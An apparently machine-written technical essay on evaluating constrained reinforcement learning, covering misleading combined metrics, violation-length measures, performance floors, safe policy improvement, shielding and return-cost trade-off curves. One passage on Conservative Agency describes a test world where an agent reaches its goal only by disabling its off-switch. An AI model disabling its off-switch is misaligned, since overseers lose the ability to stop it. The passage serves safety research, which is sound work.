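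The two ICRL settings have the same ratio, 1.06, although one has five times the cost of the other and more than three times the return. On a plot of return against cost, the ratio depends only on the slope of the line from the baseline to the agent, so all agents on one such line have the same ratio. For example, running VICRL on half of all episodes and unconstrained SAC on the other half would halve the drops in both return and cost. The ratio would stay at 1.78, but the average cost would rise from 5 to 199.

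The formula includes neither a cost limit nor a minimum return. On PointCircle2, an agent that cut cost by 2% and return by 1% would get a ratio of 2, higher than any method in the study, even though its cost would still be about 384. On PointGoal1, SafeQIL has the highest ratio of any method, but it keeps only 19% of SAC's return and would still exceed Ji and colleagues' cost limit of 25. The person earned a return of 11.39, more than twice SafeQIL's, with no cost, which would give a ratio of 1.71. SafeQIL's first place therefore mostly reflects how poorly the other methods did.

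The formula also gives misleading results when safety and return improve together. On CarPush2, a box-pushing task, SAC returned 1.50 with a cost of 245, while the person returned 7.46 with a cost of 0. The person's percentage drop in return is then −397%, which gives a ratio of −0.25. That ratio is worse than those of all the learning methods on the task, including one whose return fell to −9.05.

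The ratio does order agents correctly when they have the same cost or the same return, provided both drops are positive. Papadopoulos and Vouros also publish the raw scores and don't rely on the ratio alone. On CarPush2, SAC-GAIL has a better ratio than SafeQIL (1.30 against 0.54), but they recommend SafeQIL where strict safety comes first, because its cost is 57, compared with 88 for SAC-GAIL.

A second version of the metric uses pessimistic scores, adding one standard deviation to cost and subtracting one from return. This reverses the order on CarButton1, a button-pressing task. SAC-GAIL leads by 0.68 to 0.64 on the averages, but SafeQIL leads by 0.39 to 0.34 on the pessimistic scores. The standard deviations come from only three seeds, so the reversal is weak evidence. Neither agent is much use anyway, with average returns of 0.14 and −3.81 compared with 14.11 for the person.

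*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems from operations research, merges the scores more carefully. It first identifies the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both reward and violation. It then computes a weighted score at 101 weights, from all safety to all reward, to show how much the winner depends on the weight. These scores should still be read with caution, because scaling violations to between 0 and 1 can make a very large violation look modest.

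### Baselines near zero

Percentage losses can look dramatic when the baseline return is small. On CarPush2, SAC returned 1.50 and VICRL returned −9.05, a 703% drop. SAC-GAIL returned 0.76, which is 51% of SAC's return but 106% of PPO's return in one of the two settings tested, even though the two baselines differ by less than one unit of reward. The person scored 7.46, which suggests that neither baseline had really learned to push the box.

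A weak baseline can also inflate a safe agent's retained return. On Ji and colleagues' PointPush1 task, PPO returned 0.82, while a constrained method called RCPO returned 4.35 and stayed within the limit. RCPO's retained return is therefore 530%, a sign that PPO fell far short of the unconstrained optimum.

Negative baselines are worse, because they give lower-scoring agents higher percentages. If the baseline returns −10 and the safe agent −20, the safe agent "retains" 200%. Zhao and colleagues deal with negative returns by shifting all the scores in an experiment upwards until the lowest is above zero. Each agent's retained return then depends on how badly the worst algorithm in the experiment scores. Suppose TRPO returns 10 and a safe agent returns 5, so the safe agent retains 0.50. If the worst algorithm scores −5, adding just over 5 to every return raises the safe agent's figure to about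 0.67. If the worst scores −35, the same method raises it to about 0.89.

A fixed reference point is better. An engineer can take a policy that does nothing useful, such as standing still or acting at random, and subtract its return from both the agent's and the baseline's before dividing. If the baseline barely beats that policy, no percentage will be informative, and the engineer should train a better baseline or report only the raw returns.

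### Return that doesn't track the task

Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for partial progress, because agents learn slowly when they are rewarded only for success. All the standard Safety Gym tasks use them. Suppose a robot starts 2 metres from its goal, earns 1 per metre of progress and earns a bonus of 1 on arrival. If it always stops 20 centimetres short to avoid a hazard, it collects 1.8 of a possible 3. Its retained return is 60%, even though it never completes the task.

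*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) instead counts the training attempts that reach the goal and, separately, those that reach it without any violation. These counts stay comparable when the environment changes, for instance when new obstacles lengthen the safe route and change the reward for a perfect run. But the second count excludes an attempt whether its violation is brief or long, so it suits a ban on violations better than a limit on expected cost.

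Some returns already include a safety penalty. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) points out that many standard environments combine a task reward with a penalty for events such as collisions, and its own performance plots use the combined score. Including the penalty makes the performance loss look smaller, because the unsafe baseline incurs the larger penalty. If the score subtracts 0.1 per unit of cost, the robot with a return of 12 and a cost of 30 falls to 9, while PPO falls from 20 to 12.5. The retained return rises from 60% to 72%, although neither agent behaves differently. Anyone measuring performance loss should remove the penalty from the reward first.

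### Averages over unlike tasks

Ji and colleagues summarise a comparison of software libraries by dividing the average return score by the average cost score over ten tasks. Their version of PPO-Lagrangian has the highest ratio, 0.64. Its average cost score is 0.69, below the limit of 1, but it broke the limit on three of the ten tasks. Low cost scores on other tasks offset the violations in the average. Safety Gym's violation formula prevents this by counting every agent within the limit as zero before averaging.

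Dividing by cost also rewards agents for staying further below the cost limit than they need to. Halving an already safe cost from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the score, and an agent that does almost nothing can score extremely high. On DoggoGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian kept 5% of PPO's return and had zero cost, so the ratio for that task alone would be infinite.

The average return is also hard to interpret, because it combines two groups of tasks with different results. In six of the ten tasks, the agent earns more by moving faster but incurs cost by going too fast, so almost any safe agent has to give up a good deal of return. PPO-Lagrangian kept an average of 55% of the return on those six tasks and 28% on the four navigation tasks, for an overall average of 44%.

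One weak baseline can distort an average. RCPO's mean retained return over Ji and colleagues' 20 navigation tasks is 78%, but it is 55% without PointPush1, where RCPO earned 530% of the baseline's return. Reporting the median or listing results by task would prevent this.

### Long runs of violations

Average cost doesn't distinguish many short violations from a few long ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, give an example of two paths with similar total cost. One path stays in a forbidden zone for 8 steps in a row, while the other never stays for more than 3. Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), measures the longest stretch:

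$$
\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]
$$

*D* is a batch of episodes that the agent collects during training. The value for each episode τ in the batch is its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, *d*, divided by its length, *l*. The batch's score is the largest of these values, and EMCC is the average score over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches.

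In the hardest version of the Circle2D test, a point must approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. CPO and WCSAC (a relative of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst episodes) had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's contained one. Taking the maximum over more episodes tends to raise EMCC, so the difference in batch size can't explain CPO's lower score.

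That doesn't make CPO safer to use. After training, its average cost was 8.28 against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's was 0.01. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third, 0.19, but it had learned a short route straight through the forbidden zone and broke the rule every time, with 9 unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. Eckel and colleagues note that reading EMCC together with the cost curve exposes such cases.

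EMCC is more useful when episodes can end early. A hopping robot that soon falls over has little time to accumulate cost, so its average cost looks low. In the first third of training on such a task, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs than a method based on SAC, but its episodes were much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian also had the higher EMCC, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. Overheating for eight minutes without a break probably does more damage than overheating for eight separate minutes with time to cool in between. For collisions, several short violations may be worse, since eight brief impacts can hurt eight people, while one long contact may be a robot leaning against a wall.

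Other measures describe the spread of cost more directly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports both a violation rate and the average excess in episodes that break the limit. If nine episodes have no cost and the tenth has a cost of 250, the average is 25, which just meets the usual limit, but the violation rate is 10% and the average excess is 225. *CSPO* (2026) tracks how often an agent exceeds its limit after the first 30% of training, how long it takes to recover and how much return it keeps while recovering.

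### Losses outside the return

Two agents can reach the same final return at very different speeds. Tomilin and colleagues measure this difference with reward efficiency, the area under the learning curve divided by the length of training and by the best final return of any method on that task. Suppose the best final return is 12. An agent that reaches 12 almost at once and stays there scores close to 1, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 12 over the whole run scores 0.5. In their results, methods rank differently by reward efficiency than by final return.

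Methods can also train for the same number of steps under different conditions. Two of the methods that Zhao and colleagues test use a learned estimate of cost to correct unsafe actions. Both spend the first third of training as plain TRPO, with no protection, to gather data for that estimate. This leaves them fewer steps to learn with the safety mechanism on, and on a physical robot the unprotected third could be the most expensive part of the project.

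Human effort is also easy to overlook. SafeQIL needs a skilled person to record demonstrations for every task, and recording more didn't help much. When Papadopoulos and Vouros tried two, four and eight times as many demonstrations on two tasks, most methods got worse, which they attribute to the demonstrator's habits changing between sessions.

Some safety mechanisms need extra computation only during training. CPO solves a harder optimisation problem at each update, but the finished policy is an ordinary neural network that runs as fast as an unconstrained one. Mechanisms that correct actions also need extra computation after training. GUARD includes two of these. One looks for the nearest safe action at every step, using a single formula if there is one constraint and solving an optimisation problem if there are several. The other makes repeated small adjustments to the action.

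The delay added by a safety mechanism rarely affects a benchmark score, because a typical simulator pauses until it receives the next action. A real robot keeps moving during the delay. If it is moving at 2 metres per second, a 25-millisecond delay makes it travel another 5 centimetres before responding, which could lower its return and carry it into a hazard that the mechanism was meant to avoid. Engineers can include this loss in the measured return by timing the mechanism on the robot's own computer and delaying each action in the simulator by that amount.

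## Setting the performance floor

With a performance floor *F* alongside the cost limit, an acceptable agent has to satisfy two conditions:

$$J_c(\pi)\le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_r(\pi)\ge F$$

The owner can derive *F* from the unconstrained return, from the controller already in use, or from a standard outside the experiment. The delivery robot from the loss calculation shows how much this choice matters. Its short route has a return of 10 and a 0.1 chance of collision, its long route has a return of 6 and no collisions, and its limit is 0.05 expected collisions per trip. The table gives returns in brackets.

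| How the owner sets the floor | Floor | Trained robot (5.4) | Best safe policy (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the unconstrained optimum (10) | 8 | Fails | Passes |
| 80% of a weak unconstrained baseline (7) | 5.6 | Fails | Passes |
| No worse than the controller in use (5) | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| A delivery contract | 8.5 | Fails | Fails |

Owners should choose the floor before training. Someone who waits for the results will be tempted to call whatever the robot achieves acceptable.

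### A fraction of the unconstrained return

The simplest floor is a minimum retained return, *F* = *f* · *J_r*(π₀), where π₀ is the unconstrained baseline and *f* is a fraction such as 0.8. It requires no knowledge of the application, so it suits research comparisons, but it has all the faults of retained return. In the table, using a weak baseline instead of the optimum lowers the floor from 8 to 5.6, and a robot that always took the long route would pass.

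It is better to set the floor relative to a known maximum than to a trained baseline. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) used simulated tasks whose reward per step cannot exceed 1, and set the floor at 0.9.

Even then, the fraction isn't tied to what people need from the agent. A warehouse can probably accept a robot that moves 80% as many boxes as an unconstrained one, but an autopilot that completes 80% as many landings is useless.

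### No worse than the current controller

An operator who already has a working controller can use its return as the floor. Researchers call the resulting problem safe policy improvement, and usually study it in offline learning. The new policy has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(J_r(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge J_r(\pi_b)-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where π_b is the current policy, ζ is a permitted shortfall and δ is the permitted chance of missing the floor. Despite the name, an algorithm can meet this condition without improving anything. If the current policy returns 7 and ζ is 0.5, the floor is 6.5.

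High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, estimates the new policy's return from episodes recorded under the old policy. It weights each episode by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old one. Suppose the short route returns 10 and the long route returns 6, and the old controller takes the short route on a quarter of trips while the new one would take it on half. Each recorded short trip then gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2 and each long trip gets 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, so the estimate is 0.25 × 2 × 10 + 0.75 × 2/3 × 6 = 8, which is the new policy's true return. The algorithm then computes a lower bound on the return that holds with high probability, and adopts the new policy only if that bound is above the floor. When episodes contain many decisions, the weights for each decision multiply, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate.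 The lower bound then falls so far that the algorithm keeps the old policy even when the new one is better.

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs less data. It changes the old policy only where the recorded data can support the change. If an action's count in a given state is at or below a threshold, the new policy must choose it there with the same probability as the old policy. Among the other actions, the new policy can shift probability to whichever looks best.

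SPIBB relies on the old policy being safe, because it copies that policy wherever data is scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) removes this assumption by adding a shield. The method uses the recorded data to compute a range for each transition probability, with 90% confidence that all the ranges contain the true values. The shield then blocks an action if its worst-case chance of leading to a violation, given those ranges, exceeds a threshold. The method also applies the shield to the old policy, spreading the probability of blocked actions equally over the permitted ones.

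The shielded old policy becomes the new reference, so the guaranteed return can be lower than what the old policy earned without the shield. For example, the controller that uses the short route on a quarter of trips returns 7. A shield that bans the short route reduces its return to 6, and the guarantee then applies to 6. That guarantee doesn't protect an operator whose business depends on a return of 7. Reports of such a guarantee should give the old policy's return both with and without the shield.

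Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded versions of SPIBB and of a second algorithm had higher average returns than the unshielded versions, and the gain was larger in the worst 1% of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded versions usually ended up with similar returns.

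Two details of the experiments weaken these results as evidence about floors. First, the old policies mixed a hand-written policy with random moves, which made up half of the mixture in three benchmarks and 95% in the fourth, so being no worse than the old policy is a low standard. Second, unsafe states carried negative rewards, so some of the improvement in return came directly from avoiding them. On the icy grid with little data, the shielded agents avoided the holes but never reached the goal. They did much better than agents that fell in, but they would have failed any floor on the success rate.

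An agent that learns while it works needs a floor during training too. Conservative exploration sets one on the running total:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}J_r(\pi_k)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,J_r(\pi_b)\quad\text{for every } t$$

Here π_k is the policy in episode *k*, and α is the fraction of the old controller's return that the owner is willing to lose while the robot learns. With α = 0.1 and an old return of 7, each ordinary trip adds 0.7 to the robot's margin above the floor. A failed experiment that returns nothing uses up 6.3 of that margin, so the robot can risk one after nine ordinary trips. The rule limits lost deliveries but not collisions, which need their own limit.

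### A standard from outside the experiment

The most meaningful floors come from the job's requirements, such as a minimum speed, success rate or clinical target. A policy π meets the floor *F* if *J*(π) ≥ *F*, where *J* measures what people care about and need not be the training reward. For example, Bohez and colleagues required a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.5 metres per second and a real robot arm to keep an object visible to a camera 95% of the time.

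Some fields already publish such floors. nuPlan, a benchmark for self-driving planners, scores a planner zero in any scenario where its car makes less than 20% of the recorded human driver's progress. A planner therefore can't score well by staying parked. In diabetes care, a 2019 international consensus recommended that most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes keep their glucose within a target range for more than 70% of the time and below it for less than 4%. An agent that doses insulin could use the first figure as its performance floor and the second as a safety limit.

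The two examples differ greatly in strictness. nuPlan's 20% threshold only screens out cars that barely move, and a car that just passed would still frustrate its passengers. Such a low threshold works for scoring because nuPlan also rewards further progress. An owner deciding whether to put an agent into service needs a floor high enough to make the service worth having.

The owner also has to state the period and the population that the floor covers. A robot can meet a 95% success rate over all deliveries while failing every delivery to one building, if that building receives no more than 5% of the total. If that would be unacceptable, each building needs its own floor.

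### Why a floor cannot replace a safety limit

Some researchers define safety itself as a minimum return. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call a learning algorithm safe if, with high probability, it never outputs a policy that performs below a given threshold. Ray and colleagues object to relying on return alone, because it doesn't separate how well the agent does its task from how much harm it causes.

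The delivery robot shows that they are right. The controller that takes the short route on three trips in four passes any floor up to 9, but has 50% more collisions than the limit allows. Raising the floor would lead to more collisions, because the controller can earn a higher return only by taking the dangerous short route more often. Subtracting a collision penalty from the return only brings back the problem of choosing the right penalty.

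But the objection applies only to a performance floor used in place of a safety limit, not to one used alongside it. When the two are separate conditions, an agent has to deliver enough and also keep collisions within the limit, however well it does on either one. Berducci and Grosu themselves separate safety from performance when they specify a task. They give safety requirements their own cost signal and limit, and rank them above reaching the target, which ranks above comfort. In their example, a cart balancing a pole has to pass beneath a hanging obstacle. It may tilt the pole uncomfortably far to get through, but the episode counts as a failure if the pole falls or hits the obstacle.

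### Training an agent to meet the floor

Bohez and colleagues turn the usual constrained problem around, so that the floor becomes the constraint:

$$\min_\pi\; J_e(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_r(\pi)\ge F$$

In the experiments, *J_e* is the robot's effort, measured as motor force or electrical power, but the same formula works with a safety cost. If the delivery robot's performance floor is 7, the policy that meets it with the fewest collisions takes the short route on a quarter of trips, for 0.025 expected collisions. The usual formula would give a policy with a return of 8 and 0.05 expected collisions. Both policies meet the performance floor and the collision limit. The owner should prefer the first if reducing collisions below the limit still matters, and the second if it doesn't.

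The training method is Lagrangian, but the weight λ multiplies return instead of cost, so it rises while the agent is below the floor and falls once the agent is above it. Agents rarely meet a performance floor when training begins, which rules out methods that need a starting policy within the constraint. Bohez and colleagues therefore start λ at its maximum, so the agent first learns to do the task with little regard for effort, then learns to do it with less effort. That order is harmless when the extra effort only uses electricity in a simulator. If the agent were instead minimizing collisions on a physical robot, most of them would probably happen early, while it was still trying to reach the floor.

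They compared this method with training on reward alone in three simulated tasks, with a floor of 0.9 on the average reward per step:

| Task | Agent | Reward, whole episode | Reward, second half | Effort, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | With floor | 0.891 | 0.998 | 0.30 |
| Cart-pole | Reward only | 0.885 | 1.000 | 1.92 |
| Humanoid standing | With floor | 0.961 | 0.998 | 5.6 |
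| Humanoid standing | Reward only | 0.964 | 0.993 | 37.2 |
| Humanoid walking | With floor | 0.869 | 0.903 | 21.6 |
| Humanoid walking | Reward only | 0.953 | 0.984 | 26.8 |

For standing, the floor allowed the agent to cut its effort by 85% with almost no loss of reward, because most of the original effort was wasted on rapid jerks between extreme forces. For walking, effort fell by about 20% and reward by 9%, because a walker can save effort by slowing down. The agent slowed until its performance was close to the floor, as the formula predicts.

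The walker meets the floor in the second half of the episode but not over the whole episode. On cart-pole, neither agent averages 0.9 over the whole episode, because the cart earns little reward while it is still swinging the pole upright. A full-episode floor of 0.9 might be impossible for any policy on cart-pole, but the same floor is easy to meet in the second half.

In the four-legged robot experiments, the floor was a walking speed and the agent minimised power use. When Bohez and colleagues used a fixed penalty on power instead, the robot ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second under one setting, and stood still when the penalty was tripled. Results improved when they stopped rewarding speed above the target, but with a target of 0.5 metres per second, the robot trained with the best fixed penalty still overshot by 0.13 and used 251 watts. The robot trained with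 a floor overshot by 0.05 and used 143 watts.

A floor on average speed also lets a robot alternate between moving slowly and moving fast. Bohez and colleagues addressed this by making λ depend on the robot's state, which applies the floor to the expected return from every state the robot visits. Training with a single λ swung between policies that were too slow and too fast, while the state-dependent λ kept speed closer to the target and slightly reduced power use.

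They also trained one agent to accept any target speed up to 0.5, so that an operator could change the floor later. But at 0.5 this agent used 361 watts, two and a half times as much as the agent trained for that speed alone. When they asked for 0.6, outside its training range, it fell short by 0.04 and used 774 watts.

The hardware test used the robot arm, which held a 5-centimetre cube and had to reach a given point behind obstacles while keeping the cube visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, the agent improved only visibility. Once it met the 95% floor, it began learning to reach the target, and visibility stayed nearly constant. It learned to follow the outline of the obstacles and turn the arm's wrist to keep the cube facing the camera.

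*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach, maximising task return under a limit on average power in watts. This is the better choice when the battery is the fixed requirement, but if the mission is fixed, it makes more sense to set a floor on task return and have the agent minimise power use.

### Ranking the two goals

Thresholded lexicographic ordering, a rule from multi-objective reinforcement learning, compares policies on one goal at a time. Achievement beyond a threshold on the first goal does not count, and the second goal breaks ties. Suppose the first goal is return, with a threshold of 7, and the second is fewer collisions. A policy with a return of 8 and 0.05 collisions ties on return with a policy that has a return of 7.2 and 0.03 collisions, and the latter ranks higher because it has fewer collisions.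 A policy with a return of 6 and no collisions ranks below both.

The order matters most when the agent can't reach both thresholds. If the owner of the delivery robot sets a floor of 9 and ranks return first, the rule selects a policy with 0.075 expected collisions, which exceeds the safety limit. If the owner ranks safety first and counts every policy within the limit as equally safe, the rule selects the safe policy with the highest return, which is 8 and so below the floor. Ranking safety first is the sensible default for a serious hazard, because an owner who ranks return first has decided, perhaps without noticing, to go ahead with the task whatever the risk.

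### Loosening a penalty until the agent is useful

Engineers can also search for the floor from the safe side, starting with a safety mechanism so strict that the agent does nothing and relaxing it until the agent becomes useful. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest this for a penalty on side effects. Their agent receives

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

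where *R* is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and *Q_i* measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal *i* from then on. The other goals are random. The idea is that breaking a vase or wedging a crate in a corner changes what the agent could achieve under many different goals, so a penalty on such changes discourages damage that nobody thought to list. In this formula λ is a fixed weight that the designer chooses, and training doesn't adjust it.

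In their small grid worlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. Once the episode ends, the agent can't pursue any other goal, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. At their default of 0.67, finishing is worth 0.33. When λ was very small, side effects returned in a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it only until the agent behaves usefully is therefore less likely to deploy an overly reckless agent.

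The procedure assumes that some setting of λ is both useful and safe, which isn't always true. In another test world, an off-switch ends the episode within two steps unless the agent disables it. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished. A designer who kept lowering λ until the agent reached the goal would get an agent that disables its off-switch. The designer therefore needs to check for harm at every setting and stop when it appears, even if the agent is still useless.

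### When the cost limit is uncertain

So far the owner has known the limit *d*, but sometimes it has to be estimated from data, as with the safe dose of a new drug or the safe following distance on an unfamiliar road. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study an agent that estimates its limits while it learns. They compute a margin of error for each estimate, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The agent can then aim for the strict end of that range (pessimistic) or the lenient end (optimistic).

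If the delivery robot's limit is 0.05 ± 0.02 expected collisions, a pessimistic robot aims for 0.03 and can earn a return of at most 7.2, which is 2.8 below the unconstrained optimum of 10. An optimistic robot aims for 0.07 and can earn at most 8.8, a loss of 1.2. If the true limit is 0.05, the pessimistic robot loses 0.8 more return than safety requires, and the optimistic robot's expected collisions are 40% over the limit.

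Uncertainty about the limit can therefore make an achievable floor look impossible. A floor of 7.5 requires 0.0375 expected collisions, which is within the true limit but above the pessimistic one. A robot using the pessimistic limit could meet the floor if the margin shrank from 0.02 to 0.0125. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, that would take about 2.6 times as many. Collecting them may well take less effort than debating the floor.

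Zuo and He prove that for both kinds of agent, total lost reward and total violation grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the totals are at most about ten times as large, so the average per episode keeps falling. They conclude that pessimism reduces violations but increases lost reward. They are almost certainly right about the direction, since every policy that meets the strict limit also meets the lenient one. But their theorems give upper bounds of the same order for both agents, which don't show how large the difference would be in practice. Zuo and He also propose aiming for a point between the two extremes, but their proofs cover only the extremes.

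### When the floor and the limit conflict

An agent may miss its floor because it trained badly or because its shield is too restrictive, even when a safe policy could meet the floor. To check whether one could, compute the trade-off curve, if possible, which gives the highest return at each level of cost. For the delivery robot, the curve reaches 8 at the cost limit of 0.05, so no safe policy can meet the contract's requirement of 8.5.

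Training an agent on requirements it cannot meet can produce a policy that nobody wants. In a Lagrangian method, the weight on an unsatisfied constraint keeps rising until almost nothing else affects what the agent learns. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) describes a simulated monitoring robot that had to spend as much time as possible in one area and at least a set time in each of two others. The researchers chose minimum times that the robot could not meet, and an ordinary constrained algorithm produced a robot that did not monitor the first area at all.

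Their remedy is to let the algorithm relax the requirements, at a price. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, had developed the idea for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. The designer chooses a function *h*(*u*) for how bad it is to relax a limit by *u*. If *R*(*d*) is the best return at limit *d*, the algorithm looks for the point where one more unit of relaxation would add as much to the price as to the return:

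$$h'(u)=R'(d+u)$$

The right-hand side is also the Lagrange multiplier λ at the relaxed limit, so the algorithm can estimate it during training. A common choice is the quadratic penalty *h*(*u*) = β*u*²/2, which *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) applies to constraints on the layers of a neural network. The best relaxation is then λ/β, so limits that reduce performance more are relaxed more. In the monitoring task, Ding and colleagues' algorithm relaxed one minimum time more than the other, and the robot divided its time among all three areas.

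For the delivery robot, return rises by 40 units for each additional expected collision allowed per trip, so λ is 40. With β = 4,000, the algorithm relaxes the limit from 0.05 to 0.06, which raises the return from 8 to 8.4. That is still below the contract's floor of 8.5. The algorithm balances return against the penalty for relaxing the limit and doesn't take the floor into account, so meeting the contract would require lowering β to 3,200 or less.

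The shape of the relaxation penalty matters as well as its size. A quadratic penalty is almost zero for very small relaxations, so the algorithm will always loosen a limit at least slightly if it is reducing return. That may be fine for motor wear or a power budget, but it means that a limit on injuries will also be loosened whenever it reduces return. A penalty that starts out steep can prevent this. If it starts at more than 40 per unit of relaxation, the delivery robot's limit stays at 0.05. Hounie and colleagues point out that a purely linear relaxation penalty generally works like an ordinary fixed penalty for violating the limit.

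A shield can also relax its safety threshold. When no action in a state meets the threshold, Galesloot and colleagues' shield permits the action that comes closest, along with any others that are nearly as good. It has to permit something in such states because the agent must still act. An operator who reads only the nominal threshold wouldn't know that this happens, so engineers should record how often the fallback operates and how much risk it allows.

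If the limit protects people, the owner can hold it fixed and relax only the floor. The policy with the smallest shortfall is then the same best safe policy as before, so the owner has to renegotiate the contract or improve the robot's route or sensors. Failing that, someone with the authority to accept more risk could raise the limit by a quarter, to 0.0625 expected collisions, the minimum needed to meet the contract. If nobody is willing to do any of these things, the robot shouldn't take the job.

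## Drawing the curve of return against cost

Simple arithmetic was enough to draw the delivery robot's trade-off curve. For a neural network in a simulator, engineers have to measure the curve by training many agents that balance return and cost differently.

### From training runs to a curve

One way to get such agents is to train a constrained method at several cost limits. The other is to train an ordinary algorithm on reward minus λ times cost, with λ fixed during each run and different from one run to the next. The rest of the procedure is the same for both:

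1. Train several seeds at each setting.
2. Average the return and the cost of the finished agents.
3. Plot one point per setting, at the cost the agents actually incurred and not at the limit they trained under.
4. Discard each dominated point, meaning one that another point beats on return or cost without being worse on the other.
5. Draw intervals over seeds in both directions, since cost is as noisy as return.

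Step 4 introduces a bias. Some of the 25 noisy averages look best partly through luck, so the surviving points tend to be too high. Retraining the survivors with new seeds corrects this. Plotting a policy that does nothing also helps, and such a policy takes no training and often has a cost of zero.

Sweeping the limit directly targets the costs the owner cares about, but any fault in the constrained algorithm affects the results. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), PPO-Lagrangian did worse on both return and safety with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 on a simulated racing task to produce a curve for judging a new method. Tightening the limit only increased the violation, though with a single seed this could be chance. A sweep over fixed λ avoids these failures because each run is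 an ordinary learning problem, but nobody knows in advance what cost a given λ will produce. Researchers also vary other settings, such as the starting value of an adjustable λ in *SHAPO* (2026).

### The slope as a price

Let *R*(*d*) be the highest return any policy can achieve with an expected cost of at most *d*. For the delivery robot,

$$R(d)=\begin{cases}6+40d & \text{if } 0\le d\le 0.1\\ 10 & \text{if } d>0.1\end{cases}$$

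The slope of the curve is the return gained per unit of extra cost allowed. Here it is 40 per expected collision, because switching ten trips from the long route to the short one adds one expected collision and 10 × 4 = 40 units of return. Beyond a cost limit of 0.1, the slope is zero because the robot already takes the short route every time.

The slope also equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Suppose an agent maximises return minus λ times cost and has settled at a point on a smooth part of the curve. A small increase Δ in cost would raise the return by *R*′(*d*)Δ and the deduction by λΔ. If these amounts differed, the agent could do better by accepting more or less cost, so λ must equal *R*′(*d*). *CLAUSE* (2025) applies this result to an agent that answers questions from a database under limits on interaction steps and text. Each λ there measures how much accuracy one more unit of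 the limited resource would add.

At a corner in the curve, the slope drops abruptly, and every λ between the two slopes leads to the same policy. The delivery robot's curve has a corner at a limit of 0.1, where the robot behaves identically for any λ between 0 and 40.

Owners can compare the slope of the curve with the harm each collision does. If a collision does damage worth 100 units of return, loosening the limit to gain 40 units per extra collision is a bad trade. If the damage is worth 5, owners need another reason to keep the limit, such as a legal requirement.

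### Why fixed weights skip straight stretches

On a plot of return against cost, policies with the same value of return minus λ times cost lie on a straight line with slope λ. Training with a fixed λ amounts to moving that line up as far as it can go while still touching the achievable region. Where the curve bends, the line touches it at a single point. Where the curve is straight, the line can touch only one end of the straight stretch, unless the stretch also has slope λ, in which case the line touches all of it.

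The delivery robot's curve is a straight line from (0, 6) to (0.1, 10) and flat after that. As before, the robot always takes the same route under a fixed penalty, and it switches routes at λ = 40. Even a sweep over a thousand values of λ would therefore find only the two end points of the sloped line and miss the best safe policy, which lies between them.

A third route could add a corner to the curve. If it had a collision risk of 0.05 and a return of 9, the agent would choose it at any λ between 20 and 60. If its return were only 7.5, the agent would not choose it at any λ, even though neither of the other routes dominates it. Nothing would be lost by missing it, because tossing a coin between the other two routes gives a return of 8 at the same risk.

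This holds generally for limits on expected cost. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that *R* is a concave function of the limit, which means that its slope never increases as the limit loosens. They took the best policies at two limits and showed that some third policy visits each state and takes each action as often as a mixture of the two, so its return and cost lie on the line between those of the two policies. Fixed weights and cost limits therefore trace the same curve, provided the engineer joins the points from the λ sweep with straight lines. An operator can reach any point on such a line by choosing at random between two saved policies at the start of each episode.

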